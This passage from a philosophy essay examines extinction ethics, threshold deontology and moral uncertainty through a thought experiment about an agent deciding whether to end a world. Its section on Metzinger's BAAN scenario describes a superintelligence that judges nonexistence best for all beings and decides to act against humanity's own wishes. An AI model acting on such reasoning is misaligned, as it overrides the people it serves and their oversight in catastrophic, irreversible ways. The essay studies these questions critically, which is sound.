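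*Equivalence views* hold that Being Extinct adds nothing to the badness of going extinct. On these views, human extinction would not be bad if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered as a result. *Further-loss views* count Being Extinct as a separate loss, for instance of future happiness, science or art. Derek Parfit held such a view, and thought that the difference between the deaths of 99% and 100% of humanity was much greater than the difference between peace and the deaths of 99%. *Pro-extinctionist views* imply that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

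A person can hold either of the two judgments without the other. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with celibacy in general but thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. Benatar would welcome the empty world, but he accepts what he calls a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, and rejects a "killing-extinction". Torres finds that most pro-extinctionists agree with Benatar and that the few who have advocated killing everyone belong to fringe groups.

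Smart's weapon is instant and painless, so the only bad thing left in Going Extinct is that people die early. Torres notes that equivalence theorists may disagree about Epicurus's question of whether death harms the person who dies. Someone who thinks it doesn't, and judges extinction only by the harm it does, would have to say the ruler does nothing bad.

Some equivalence theorists ask about wrongness instead. On T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, roughly, an act is wrong if it violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people alive now. But people could easily reject a principle that allowed one person to kill everyone else.

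In the closed world, the sums already include the good futures that people would lose. The wrong of ending it must therefore lie in the killing itself, the lack of consent, or the plans that people would never finish. The sums may already include the plans too. If well-being consists partly of satisfied desires, a future at +10 includes the satisfaction of finishing things, so counting unfinished plans as a separate wrong would count that satisfaction twice.

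Someone can therefore think the world is very bad and still think it wrong to end it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* makes this reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had used the world destruction argument in an essay against giving suffering more weight than happiness. Writers such as Clark Wolf and Jamie Mayerfeld give suffering more weight but also hold other values that forbid destroying the world. Popper seems to have thought something similar. By Ord's account, he granted that Smart's conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were the criterion of right action, but said he had never meant it as one. The Center disputes other parts of Ord's reading but agrees that Popper was not a utilitarian.

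### Häyry's red button

Matti Häyry has tried to build the objection to killing into negative utilitarianism itself. In *Exit Duty Generator* (2023), he replaces suffering with the frustration of two basic needs, to avoid suffering and to run one's own life, which he treats as independent and equally important.

Under his theory, nobody has a duty to step in when something frustrates a person's needs if that person is autonomous and accepts it, or can get rid of it without help. Otherwise, other people have a provisional duty to step in. That duty is confirmed if stepping in would not frustrate anyone else's basic needs. If it would, the theory does not settle the case, and we have to decide it by further argument.

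Häyry then imagines a Big Red Button that would make humanity vanish. Continued existence frustrates humanity's needs, but humanity accepts it, so nobody has a duty to press the button. Those who disagree may decide only about their own lives. He thinks extinction would be sensible if all of humanity chose it, but still not a duty. He extends some of this protection to other animals, which generally try to stay alive and may in their own way want to.

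The argument treats humanity as a single agent that can accept its own suffering. But in the closed world with 50 terrible lives, the other 950 people may accept the world as it is while the 50 do not. If someone can relieve those 50 without harming the rest, Häyry's questions yield a clear duty to do so. If the only way to relieve them is to end everything, the needs of the two groups conflict and the theory defers the case. Häyry's procedure therefore creates no duty to press the button, but when some people have not accepted their suffering, it doesn't show on its own that pressing the button would be wrong.

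### A machine that thinks we would be better off

Häyry relies on people's acceptance of their own lives. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger asks whether that acceptance might be a mistake. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), he imagines a superintelligence that knows far more than we do, reasons better about ethics, and sincerely respects our interests. It discovers that bad experience outweighs good for almost all living creatures, and that evolution has left them unable to notice. It also observes that most people think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier, and infers that we value minimising suffering more than we realise. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that nonexistence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet.

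In the story, people cannot see this because of what Metzinger calls *existence bias*, a deep tendency to do almost anything to go on existing. The story ends with the machine deciding to act benevolently, without describing what it does next. Metzinger says the scenario is not a prediction and assigns it no probability. He adds that anti-natalists do not generally call for killing anyone. The machine's conclusion is about future beings, so it supports not creating them but leaves open what to do about people already alive. He also considers a happier possibility, in which the machine helps us change our brains so that our lives become worth living, though wild animals would still suffer.

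In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor objects that the story leaves out the most important step. Somebody has to tell the machine what counts as working out our values. If it learns them from the choices people make, it will never find an existence bias, because it will treat the choice to live as showing what they value. If it instead works out what people would want with better information and more consistent views, it could resolve their conflicting wishes in many ways that lead to different answers. The machine's verdict would partly reflect decisions its makers had made on everyone's behalf.

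Gloor thinks the idea of existence bias has merit, but objects that Metzinger considers only how life feels and ignores people's goals and what gives their lives meaning. Someone who would rather suffer and finish her work than not exist may not be making a mistake. Gloor hopes for a future that people with very different values could support, which he thinks probably rules out universal anti-natalism.

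If existence bias is real, it weakens the survey evidence about which lives are worth living. It does much less to justify overriding people, because a patient's refusal of an operation is still a refusal even if it comes from irrational fear.

### A constraint with a limit

*Deontological* theories hold that some acts are wrong because of the kind of act they are, even when they would have the best outcome. Absolute versions forbid killing an innocent person whatever the consequences. Many people find that too strict, and *threshold deontology* is the usual compromise. Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold*, takes the legal philosopher Michael Moore as its representative. On Moore's view, you may not kill one innocent person to save two or three others, but if the number is large enough, the killing becomes permissible and perhaps required. Preventing something horrible counts for more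 than making well-off people even better off, so the replacement cases are unlikely to reach the threshold.

If each killing in the closed world has a weight of 20, in addition to the future it takes away, ending the world scores −20,000 instead of 0. On the Total View, keeping it scores 10,000 − 110*s*, which is still better than ending it with 272 terrible lives (−19,920) but worse with 273 (−20,030). The value threshold remains at 91, but the action threshold has moved to 273. With 91 to 272 terrible lives, the world is worse than nothing, but the agent must not end it.

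The weight applies to each victim. If the agent instead counted 20 once for the whole act, the line would move only from 91 to 92.

A weight of 20 is also lower than it looks. If one person with a future at +10 is killed to save several others with similar futures, the killing counts as a loss of 10 for the future and 20 for the wrong, so saving four people would justify it. Thomas Nagel once suggested fifty as an example of the number of deaths that might override the prohibition on murder. A threshold of fifty would require a weight of about 485.

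| Weight of each killing | People one killing must save | Terrible lives needed, if the weight covers everyone | Terrible lives needed, if it covers only people with good futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 91 | 91 |
| 20 | 4 | 273 | 231 |
| 50 | 7 | 546 | 376 |
| 100 | 12 | None | 524 |
| 485 | 50 | None | 832 |

In the third column, once the weight reaches 100, killing someone is at least as bad as the worst future it could spare them, so even 1,000 terrible lives would not be enough. Someone who shares Nagel's intuition about murder would therefore never be justified in ending the closed world. The last column assumes that everyone with a terrible future would consent to the ending and everyone else would refuse. As the weight increases, the number of terrible lives needed to justify the ending approaches 1,000, where nobody would refuse.

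An agent might well be unsure of the weight. Suppose it gives a credence of 25% to each of 0, 20, 50 and 485, and applies the weight to everyone. On the Total View, its credence that ending the world would be justified reaches 25% at 91 terrible lives, 50% at 273 and 75% at 546, and never goes higher. At 91, the world is worse than nothing on all three theories of value, but the agent's credence that ending it would be wrong is still 75%.

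This uncertainty can matter more than the disagreement about value. Without any weight on killing, the line falls at 1 for the negative utilitarian account of value, 37 for the critical-level view and 91 for the Total View. If each theory is combined with a weight of 20 on killing, measured on its own scale, the lines rise to 201, 219 and 273.

A rule that lets the agent act once its credence that it would be doing wrong is low enough needs a cut-off, which may be arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney raises this objection to a similar rule for people who are unsure whether an act would violate a constraint, because it is unclear where the cut-off comes from. Threshold deontology already faces the same objection about how many lives must be at stake before a constraint may be violated.

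### Is any threshold arbitrary?

In Ellis's *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992), terrorists threaten to kill hostages unless you murder someone. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, so there must be a number at which the act becomes right. But there seems to be no good reason for choosing one number over the next, and the difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary.

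Ellis thinks the difficulty comes from comparing two unlike things. Murder is supposed to be wrong independently of its consequences, while the deaths it would prevent matter as consequences. If there is no common scale for the two, we can't say how many deaths outweigh one murder. We get the answer of 273 in the closed world only because we put the wrong of killing on the same scale as well-being, which Ellis doubts we can do.

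One reply is that a wise person can judge such cases without a formula. Ellis answers that the judgment must be based on something, and nobody has said what. Another reply is that there is a right number but we don't know it. Ellis finds this hard to believe, since nothing more we could learn about the deaths of 27 people seems likely to explain why the line falls there.

The most popular reply is that the threshold is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from other men, but some men are clearly bald. Ellis accepts that the change from wrong to right might be gradual, but a defender of the threshold still has to explain why it happens roughly between 50 and 60 and not between 7 and 20. We can rely on general agreement about which shades are clearly red, but agreement can't settle a moral question in this way, because a person has to be able to criticise the morality of their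 own group.

A defender can answer that threshold deontology is meant to make sense of ordinary moral judgments, so those judgments are the right evidence. Where people become unsure, both killing and refusing may be permissible. This is a reasonable way to think about hostages, but it is less promising for the closed world, because hardly anyone has a settled opinion about how many terrible lives would justify killing a thousand people.

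*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* also rejects the appeal to vagueness, in a debate about which beings matter morally. It defends the view that crossing a threshold makes only a moderate difference, and that large differences depend on how far apart two beings are. Something similar is true of the closed world, where moving from 272 terrible lives to 273 changes the value of the world by only 110 points, and the two options are nearly equal at both numbers. But this doesn't explain why the weight should be 20.

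Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, describes Alexander's worry that thresholds are alien additions, there only to rescue deontology from counterexamples. Moore thinks that whether Alexander is right depends on a more basic question about deontology. The table above offers a limited defence. If the weights add up as assumed here, someone who has said how many lives would justify one murder can no longer choose any threshold they like for the closed world. This makes their thresholds consistent, but it doesn't justify the number they started with.

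Ellis thinks we should look to the law. The purpose of a speed limit is to prevent death and injury. That gives us a sensible range of limits, from which we can choose arbitrarily. He suggests that we think of moral requirements as rules with the same source and aims as the law. On this approach some arbitrariness is harmless, but we first need a purpose that a threshold would serve. If the purpose of a rule against killing is to protect the people it covers, it is hard to see why it should include an exception for killing all of them.

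### Thresholds for single lives

Doctors and judges already have to decide whether a child's future is so bad that it would be better to stop treatment. *Worth living or worth dying*, a study of public attitudes to these decisions, defines a life not worth living as one in which the future burdens for the individual outweigh the benefits, regardless of the child's value to other people. The closed world uses the same zero level.

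The ethicist Dominic Wilkinson puts the line for newborns slightly higher. *Should Clinically Assisted Hydration and Nutrition Ever Be Withdrawn for a Neonate* explains that he would permit withdrawing life support from some infants whose lives would probably be a little above zero. His reasons are that the prognosis is uncertain, that we may be wrong about the ethics, and that caring for the child can be a heavy burden. He thinks keeping a child alive in a life not worth living may be worse than letting a child die who would have had a restricted life. However, infants' brains can adapt, and the extent of an impairment may not be clear until long after the decision.

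English courts have sometimes used a stricter test. In a 1990 case, Lord Justice Taylor asked whether the child, if capable of sound judgment, would consider the life tolerable. The Court of Appeal discussed his test in *W Healthcare NHS Trust v KH and Others* (2004), and also held that anyone who proposes a course leading to death bears a heavy burden of proof. A life could contain somewhat more bad than good and still be tolerable, so Taylor's threshold seems to lie below zero, while Wilkinson's lies above it.

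In 2005, the Court of Appeal rejected intolerability as the deciding test in the case of a child called Charlotte Wyatt. But according to Elliman's *An intolerable situation*, judges later came to rely on clinical guidelines that still use it. The governing principle is the child's best interests in the widest sense, which a court restated in 2022 in *Hollie Dance v Barts Health NHS Trust* (vLex).

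Most of the reasons behind these standards do not apply to people who can speak for themselves. A newborn cannot say whether its life is tolerable, and somebody has to decide whether to continue treatment. Taylor's test is a way of guessing what the child would say. We don't need to guess when we can ask people, though the test might still help with infants and animals. Wilkinson's point about the burden of care doesn't apply either, because nobody outside the closed world has to look after it. A doctor who withdraws treatment allows a patient to die of an illness, while the agent would be killing people who are mostly well.

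The best-interests test also applies to one child at a time. No court would approve ending treatment for a child with good prospects because other children were suffering. If the 50 people with terrible futures all met the test, that might justify 50 separate decisions about their care, but it would not support killing the other 950.

The burden of proof does carry over, and so does the risk that whoever judges will be prejudiced. *A Life Worth Sustaining* recalls the American case of Baby Doe, who was born with Down syndrome and a defect of the windpipe and gullet. The obstetrician testified that the child had no possibility of even a minimally adequate quality of life. Other doctors disagreed, but the parents were entitled to refuse surgery, and did. The paper argues that the risk of such prejudice is a reason to have an explicit threshold, because whoever decides should have to explain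 the basis for the decision. An agent with power over a whole world should have to do the same, and the people living there, unlike Baby Doe, could dispute the explanation.

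## Expected value within and across moral theories

So far, the agent in the closed world has known exactly how many terrible lives lie ahead. Suppose instead that it is certain of the Total View but unsure about *s*. It thinks there is a 60% chance of 50 terrible lives, which would make the world worth +4,500, and a 40% chance of 150, which would make it worth −6,500. To find the *expected value* of keeping the world, we multiply each possible value by its probability and add the results:

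0.6 × 4,500 + 0.4 × (−6,500) = +100

Ending the world would certainly score 0, so keeping it has a slightly higher expected value. If the two possibilities were equally likely, the expected value of keeping it would be −1,000. Someone who dislikes risk might not value a gamble at its expected value, but expected value is the standard starting point.

### Is the actual future worth more than nothing?

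Nobody has probabilities like these for the actual world. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Nick Beckstead have argued that preventing human extinction has enormous expected value, because so many people could live in the future. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, points out that the best-known estimates assume the average life will be well above zero for between 100 million and 10 billion years. Rising living standards and concern for a wider range of beings give some reason for optimism, but forecasts fail over far shorter periods. Philip Tetlock, who studied expert predictions about politics and economics for 20 years, found that their accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. The preprint also uses Popper's argument that we can't predict the growth of knowledge, since anyone who knew a future discovery now would already have made it.

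The preprint then argues that if we are completely ignorant about whether the long-term future will be good or bad, we should treat the two possibilities symmetrically, which makes the future's expected value about zero. Preventing extinction would then be worth roughly the lives it saved at the time, and some global health charities would be more cost-effective. The preprint considers complete ignorance plausible, and a milder ignorance that should still affect our decisions probable.

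I doubt that complete ignorance about a world means its expected value is zero. Suppose we know nothing about the number of terrible lives in the closed world and treat every number from 0 to 1,000 as equally likely. The average is 500, so on the Total View the world has an expected value of −45,000. We would get zero if we treated good and bad totals symmetrically instead, and if we know nothing, we have no basis for choosing between these two approaches.

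Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) questions a different assumption, that the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or extremely good. A dictator with permanent control of the world might never care what was good, and could give the future almost any value in between or make it much worse than nothing. So an action can make survival more likely and still lower the expected value of the future. In one of the paper's examples, a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make civilisation permanently 5% less valuable. If survival without that government would be worth 100, the government lowers the future's expected value from 99 to 95. Forethought concludes that we should work to improve future values and institutions as well as to prevent extinction.

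Rozendal (2019) argues in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* that the sign of the future's expected value also depends on moral uncertainty. A future that is good on the Total View may be bad on an *asymmetric view*, which gives more weight to bad lives than to good ones. But Rozendal adds that even if the future were worse than extinction, reducing the risks that might cause extinction could still be good, because many catastrophes would leave survivors, whose future he expects to be worse than ours would have been. So even someone who thinks extinction would be better can't conclude that increasing these risks would be good.

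### Adding up the theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that we should treat uncertainty about morality in much the same way as uncertainty about facts. They use the word *choiceworthiness* for how strongly a moral theory favours an option. If we can express it as a number, we can multiply the number from each theory by our credence in that theory and add the results. The expected choiceworthiness of an option *A* is

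EC(*A*) = *p*₁ × CW₁(*A*) + *p*₂ × CW₂(*A*) + … + *p*ₙ × CWₙ(*A*)

where *p*₁ is the credence in theory 1 and CW₁(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of *A* on that theory. *Maximising expected choiceworthiness* means choosing the option with the highest total.

In the closed world, the agent has a credence of 60% in the Total View, 25% in the critical-level view and 15% in negative utilitarianism. If a unit is worth the same on all three, the expected score for keeping the world is

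0.6 × (10,000 − 110*s*) + 0.25 × (4,000 − 110*s*) + 0.15 × (−100*s*) = 7,000 − 108.5*s*

The score is +56 with 64 terrible lives and −52.5 with 65, so the threshold is 65 terrible lives. With 50, the score is +1,575, even though the agent has a 40% credence that such a world is worse than nothing.

This is an average of judgments about value and gives no weight to killing. If the agent adds, on every theory, a weight of 20 for each person killed, the line moves from 65 to 249.

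MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord illustrate the appeal of the method with a doctor, Susan, who has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole dose would let Anne live at a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte at 100. If Susan splits it, both will live at 49. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a person's.

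Giving the whole dose to either Anne or Charlotte has an expected score of 50. Splitting it scores 49 if chimpanzees don't count and 98 if they do, for an average of 73.5. Susan knows that splitting the dose is slightly wrong whichever theory is true, but either alternative risks something much worse.

### Following a favourite theory

A simpler rule, called *My Favourite Theory*, is to act on the theory the agent finds most likely and ignore the rest. The agent's favourite is the Total View, so the threshold is 91.

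With 90 terrible lives, the agent would therefore keep the world. Compared with ending it, keeping it is better by 100 on the Total View but worse by 5,900 on the critical-level view and by 9,000 on negative utilitarianism, which gives an expected score of −2,765. If the units are comparable at all, the agent is ignoring a 40% chance of a large loss for a small gain.

The rule also depends on how we count theories. Suppose the agent notices that its 60% credence in the Total View covers three versions of that view, which differ slightly about what well-being is but give the same figures here. If it gives each version 20%, its favourite theory becomes the critical-level view, at 25%. The line drops from 91 to 37, although the agent hasn't changed its mind about anything that bears on the decision.

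Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule, proposed treating two theories as one only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they disagree. But people are usually unsure about details, so on this test they may have very little credence in their favourite theory. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits to people who are badly off. Under the rule, she should follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism favour a different option.

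Gustafsson gave up the rule in 2022. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did so because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative on every theory the person takes seriously.

We can avoid the counting problem by choosing the option most likely to be right, whichever theory makes it right. In the closed world, this again puts the line at 91, because the Total View alone has more than half the agent's credence. But this rule still doesn't account for how much is at stake.

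### Putting theories on one scale

The line at 65 depends on the assumption that a unit on one theory is worth a unit on another. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show how much can depend on this. Suppose one population has four people at a well-being level of 50 and another has sixteen at 25. On the Average View, which ranks populations by average well-being, the smaller population is better by 25. On the Total View, the larger one is better by 200. Someone with equal credence in the two views would prefer the larger population. But if we had written the Average View's scores as 50 million and 25 million, the same person would prefer the smaller one, even though the view's rankings and the relative sizes of its differences would be unchanged.

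If we multiply negative utilitarianism's scores by ten in the closed world, the expected score for keeping the world becomes 7,000 − 243.5*s*, and the line falls from 65 to 29.

| Negative utilitarianism's scores multiplied by | Where the line falls |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74 |
| 1 | 65 |
| 10 | 29 |
| 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 |

Under negative utilitarianism alone, the threshold is 1 in every row. To use the combined result, we need an *intertheoretic comparison*, a rule for putting the stakes of different theories on one scale.

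Some philosophers think no such rule exists. James Hudson gave pleasure and self-realisation as examples of values that obviously can't be compared. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer with the case of Rebecca, who is unsure which of these makes a life go well. She can have a life full of pleasure, a life of perfect self-realisation, or a life with almost as much of both, missing only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. It seems clear that she should choose the last. The example shows we can sometimes make a rough comparison, though the closed world requires a much more exact one.

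One approach is to find something the theories have in common. The Total View differs from the view that only people alive now matter in how it treats future people, but both count benefits to the living. Greaves and Ord suggest we could treat such a benefit as equally valuable on both. Similarly, all three theories in the closed world count an improvement in a terrible life from −100 to −99 as making the world one point better. Matching their units on this improvement gives the line at 65.

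This *content-based* approach seems natural for these theories, but it doesn't always give a single answer. Suppose an asymmetric view counts happiness half as much as suffering. We could say that it halves the value of happiness relative to the Total View, or that it doubles the badness of suffering. Either way, the line is at 48 on this view alone. But the view has twice as much influence on the total if we double the badness of suffering than if we halve the value of happiness. And where theories have very little in common, as with utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, it's hard to know how to start comparing them.

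Another approach uses only the spread of each theory's scores, not the theory's content. Ted Lockhart proposed *range normalisation*, which rescales each theory's scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every theory. When the only options are keeping and ending one world, this removes any difference in stakes between the theories, and the line goes back to 91.

Suppose instead that we measure the gap across every version of the closed world, from no terrible lives to 1,000. The gap is 110,000 on the Total View and the critical-level view, and 100,000 on negative utilitarianism. Making the gaps equal raises negative utilitarianism's scores by a tenth and puts the line at 64. We could also measure the gap across worlds with up to 10,000 good lives and up to 100 terrible ones. It is then 110,000 on the Total View, 50,600 on the critical-level view and 10,000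 on negative utilitarianism, and equalising the gaps puts the line at 29. The line moves even though the agent's options are the same, because we changed which other worlds we used to measure the gap.

Range normalisation also fails for a theory like the Total View if there is no limit to how good or bad a world can be, since there is then no best or worst option. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would instead give every theory the same variance, a measure of how widely a theory's scores are spread around their average. This *variance normalisation* works for some unbounded theories. But there are infinitely many possible options, so we have to decide how much each part of the range counts towards the spread, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it isn't obvious there is a principled way to do so.

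MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer a *universal scale*. They think choiceworthiness is a real quantity, somewhat like mass. If everything in the universe had twice its actual mass, the ratios between masses would be the same, but there would be more mass. Similarly, two moral theories could agree on every ranking and every ratio but differ about how much everything matters. On this account, "negative utilitarianism" names a family of theories, and the agent has to divide the 15% credence among them.

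This explains what an intertheoretic comparison could mean, but we still need to know which member of the family to believe. *Moral Uncertainty* suggests that the answer may depend on why an agent came to take a theory seriously. If the agent came to doubt that happiness has value, it has no reason to think suffering is worse than it had supposed, so the scale should stay the same. If it came to think that it had badly underestimated suffering, a larger scale makes sense. This is helpful to someone who has changed their mind recently and remembers why, but less so to someone who has always been unsure.

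A *subjectivist* position, which Greaves and Ord mention without adopting, requires each person to settle on some way of comparing theories but holds that many ways are reasonable. If this is right, two people could agree on all the facts and have the same credence in every theory, yet one could set the threshold at 65 and the other at 29 without either being mistaken.

### When the largest stakes win

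For some questions, the choice of scale matters less as the number of people grows. Suppose a population has an average well-being of 50, and we can add one person at 10. On the Total View, this makes the world better by 10, whatever the population's size. On the Average View, it makes the world worse by lowering the average, which falls by 10 if there are already three people but by only 0.04 if there are 999.

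If someone has 99% credence in the Average View and 1% in the Total View, with both on the scale above, adding the person has positive expected value once more than 395 others exist. Multiplying the Average View's scores by a million raises that number to about 396 million, but the Total View still determines the result in a large enough population.

Greaves and Ord prove a general version of this result for a wide range of axiologies. In their examples, as the population grows, the stakes on the Total View eventually become far greater than on the rival theories. The option it favours then has the highest expected value however low our credence in that view, as long as it isn't zero. Averaging across theories therefore gives the Total View more influence in large populations, which is the opposite of what some philosophers wanted. Thomas Hurka, for example, designed theories that behave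 like the Total View when the population is small and like the Average View when it is large.

The Total View can dominate even at realistic population sizes. Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect another million years, with seven billion new people each century, and that the present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. If units are matched by content, the Total View favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only present people opposes it. The sacrifice is then justified even if credence in the Total View is only about 1% of credence in the other view. Under range or variance normalisation, the result depends on the details, and the Total View may not dominate at realistic population sizes.

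Greaves and Ord assume that future lives are good. In the closed world some lives are terrible, and the result is much less decisive. Suppose 5% of the lives are terrible, and we make the world a thousand times larger.

| Theory | 1,000 lives | 1,000,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Total View | +4,500 | +4,500,000 |
| Critical level of 6 | −1,500 | −1,500,000 |
| Negative utilitarianism | −5,000 | −5,000,000 |
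| Average View (empty world counted as 0) | +4.5 | +4.5 |

The Average View's influence fades, as Greaves and Ord predict, but negative utilitarianism's stakes grow exactly as fast as the Total View's. In the larger world the threshold is 64,517 terrible lives, still about 6.5% of the population. Enlarging the world therefore does not settle the dispute between negative utilitarianism and the Total View, the two theories that disagree most about the threshold.

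Greaves and Ord say that to resist the Total View, a theory would have to oppose the option that the Total View favours by an amount that grows without limit as the population does. They think few plausible theories could meet this condition. They discuss the critical-level view as a partial exception, and show that credence in several critical levels has the same effect as credence in their weighted average. In the closed world, 60% credence in a level of 0 and 25% in a level of 6 have the same effect as 85% in a level of about 1.8.

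Rozendal argues that asymmetric views meet the condition too, since the number of bad lives can grow without limit as the population grows. He sets aside the strictest versions, including negative utilitarianism, because they favour extinction whatever the population size and because most people find them implausible. But someone can still give an implausible theory 15% credence, and its scores then go into the sum with the others.

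### A sliver of belief in an infinite wrong

High stakes become a more serious problem when a theory places no limit on them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. Doug is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which the lie is clearly right, and gives 1% credence to an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If we represent that wrongness as an infinite loss, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity, and Doug has to let the ten people die.

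The lexical threshold view could have the same effect on the closed world. Suppose the agent gives 1% credence to a lexical view on which a future at −100 is too terrible for any amount of happiness to outweigh, and divides the other 99% as before. If the agent treats each terrible life as infinitely bad on the lexical view, the line falls from 65 to 1, and it would fall just as far if the credence were one in a billion.

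Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. A method is fanatical if, for any certain gain and any probability, however small, there is a finite prize large enough that we should give up the gain for that chance of the prize. A matching condition applies to losses. Fanaticism therefore doesn't require infinite values. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) imagine a firefighting robot that can search only one of two rooms. It gives 99% credence to utilitarianism, on which the left room scores −1 and the right room −2, and 1% to a duty-based theory, on which they score −10,000 and −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot searches the right room. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is always vulnerable to fanaticism, because for any set of theories and any credence, however low,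 we can add a theory with stakes high enough to determine the choice.

Infinite values create a further difficulty when they appear on both sides. An agent with some credence in the lexical view will probably also have some in a view on which killing an innocent person is infinitely wrong. Keeping the world and ending it then both have an expected value of minus infinity, so the method can't rank them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think that everyone should have at least a little credence in theories of this kind, so the method would fail for almost every decision.

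A finite number can represent the lexical view in the closed world. One terrible life would have to outweigh at most 999 good futures, worth 9,990 in total, so scoring it at −10,000 ranks every version of the closed world in the same order as the lexical view. With a credence of 1% in this finite version, the line falls at 34. But if each added good life is worth as much as the last, no finite number works for worlds of every size.

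High stakes can also favour keeping a world. The earlier agent has a credence of 25% in each of four weights for a killing: 0, 20, 50 and 485. The average weight is 138.75, so ending the closed world has an expected score of −138,750. Keeping it scores −101,500 even if all 1,000 lives are terrible. The agent would therefore never end the world, although it is 75% sure that the right weight is 50 or less. I find this result much easier to accept than the one about the lexical view. But the arithmetic is similar, so changing the method to avoid one result may mean giving up the other.

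### Remedies and what they cost

Jacob Ross, who raised the problem, suggested either accepting the fanatical conclusion or having no more than an infinitesimal credence in theories that lead to it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both suggestions. They argue that near-certainty that absolutist views are false would be overconfident, because serious philosophers, including Kant on some interpretations, have held them. They also suggest that an absolutist theory might only rank options, without implying how much worse one is than another. We would then need some other way to include it, perhaps a voting or bargaining procedure.

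Their main reply is that the problem also arises outside morality. Someone who gives a tiny probability to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers faces it, and whatever solves that case should also work here. This may be right, but the moral version has an extra difficulty. The agent in the closed world must first decide how large a number to use for the lexical view, whereas the churchgoer at least has a description of the prize.

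One remedy is to limit how good or bad an option can be. If scores in the closed world must stay between −10,000 and 10,000, a 1% credence in the lexical view can subtract at most 100 points, and the line moves only from 65 to 64. But if the limit is a million, the line goes back to 1, so the result depends heavily on where we set the limit.

Intuition offers some support for a limit on how good a future can be. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily in a peaceful world. It would seem mad to give up that world and accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a small chance of something even better. Forethought still denies that an upper limit makes most futures in which humanity survives about equally good.

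Limiting value causes problems near the limits. With a floor of −10,000, negative utilitarianism gives the same score to a world with 100 terrible lives and a world with 1,000. Someone who held this version of the theory would therefore accept a gamble with a 1% chance of preventing all 100 lives and a 99% chance of adding 900 more. A limit on value also seems wrong for a simpler reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks whether saving one person's life counts for less because you have already saved two others.

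We could instead ignore very small credences. If the agent disregards any theory with less than 2% credence, the lexical view is excluded and the line returns to 65. But the cut-off is arbitrary, and its effect depends on how we count theories, as with My Favourite Theory. The same cut-off would exclude all 98 versions of Tracy's prioritarianism and leave only utilitarianism. Small risks also add up, so if someone ignores a 1% risk on 100 independent occasions, there is about a 63% chance that the bad outcome happens at least once.

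Szabo and colleagues would change how we combine the scores, using a *trimmed mean*. We order the theories by the score each gives an option, remove those at the top and bottom up to a set share of credence, and add up the rest. In the original closed world, trimming 10% from each end removes nothing, because each of the three theories has more than 10% credence. Trimming 20% removes negative utilitarianism and moves the line to 75. Szabo and colleagues prove that this method protects us only from theories whose total credence is no higher than the share we trim.

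They also propose using the *median*, the score with no more than half of our credence above it and no more than half below. The median is never fanatical in their sense. But when one theory has more than half of our credence, the other theories don't affect the median, however much is at stake according to them. In the closed world the Total View has 60%, so the line is back at 91. Szabo and colleagues recognise that this may be too serious a drawback and lean towards moderate trimming.

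There is also an argument for accepting some fanaticism. Suppose we can either give a benefit to one person, picked at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving a slightly larger benefit to all of them. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way, and the gamble offers a larger benefit, so refusing it seems wrong. But if we accept it, we give up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of a huge one. However, a fully fanatical agent must regard some gambles as better than any of their possible outcomes, and will sometimes give something up to avoid learning the result.

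Greaves and Ord compare these cases with two familiar ones. In *Pascal's Mugging*, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises any reward you name. However little you believe him, he can always offer enough to make handing it over worthwhile in expectation, yet agreeing seems foolish. The second case is insuring a house against a fire that will probably never happen, which is reasonable. Greaves and Ord think their results about extinction are more like insurance, because an honest inquirer should probably have a credence of at least 1% in the Total View or something close to it. They admit that other conclusions of their method are much more like the mugging, since even a tiny credence in such views can lead it to favour an enormous population of lives barely above the combined critical level over any number of excellent lives.

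The agent's 15% credence in negative utilitarianism falls on the insurance side of this comparison, so a remedy that only affects tiny credences would leave the threshold at 65.

### Whether moral doubt should guide action

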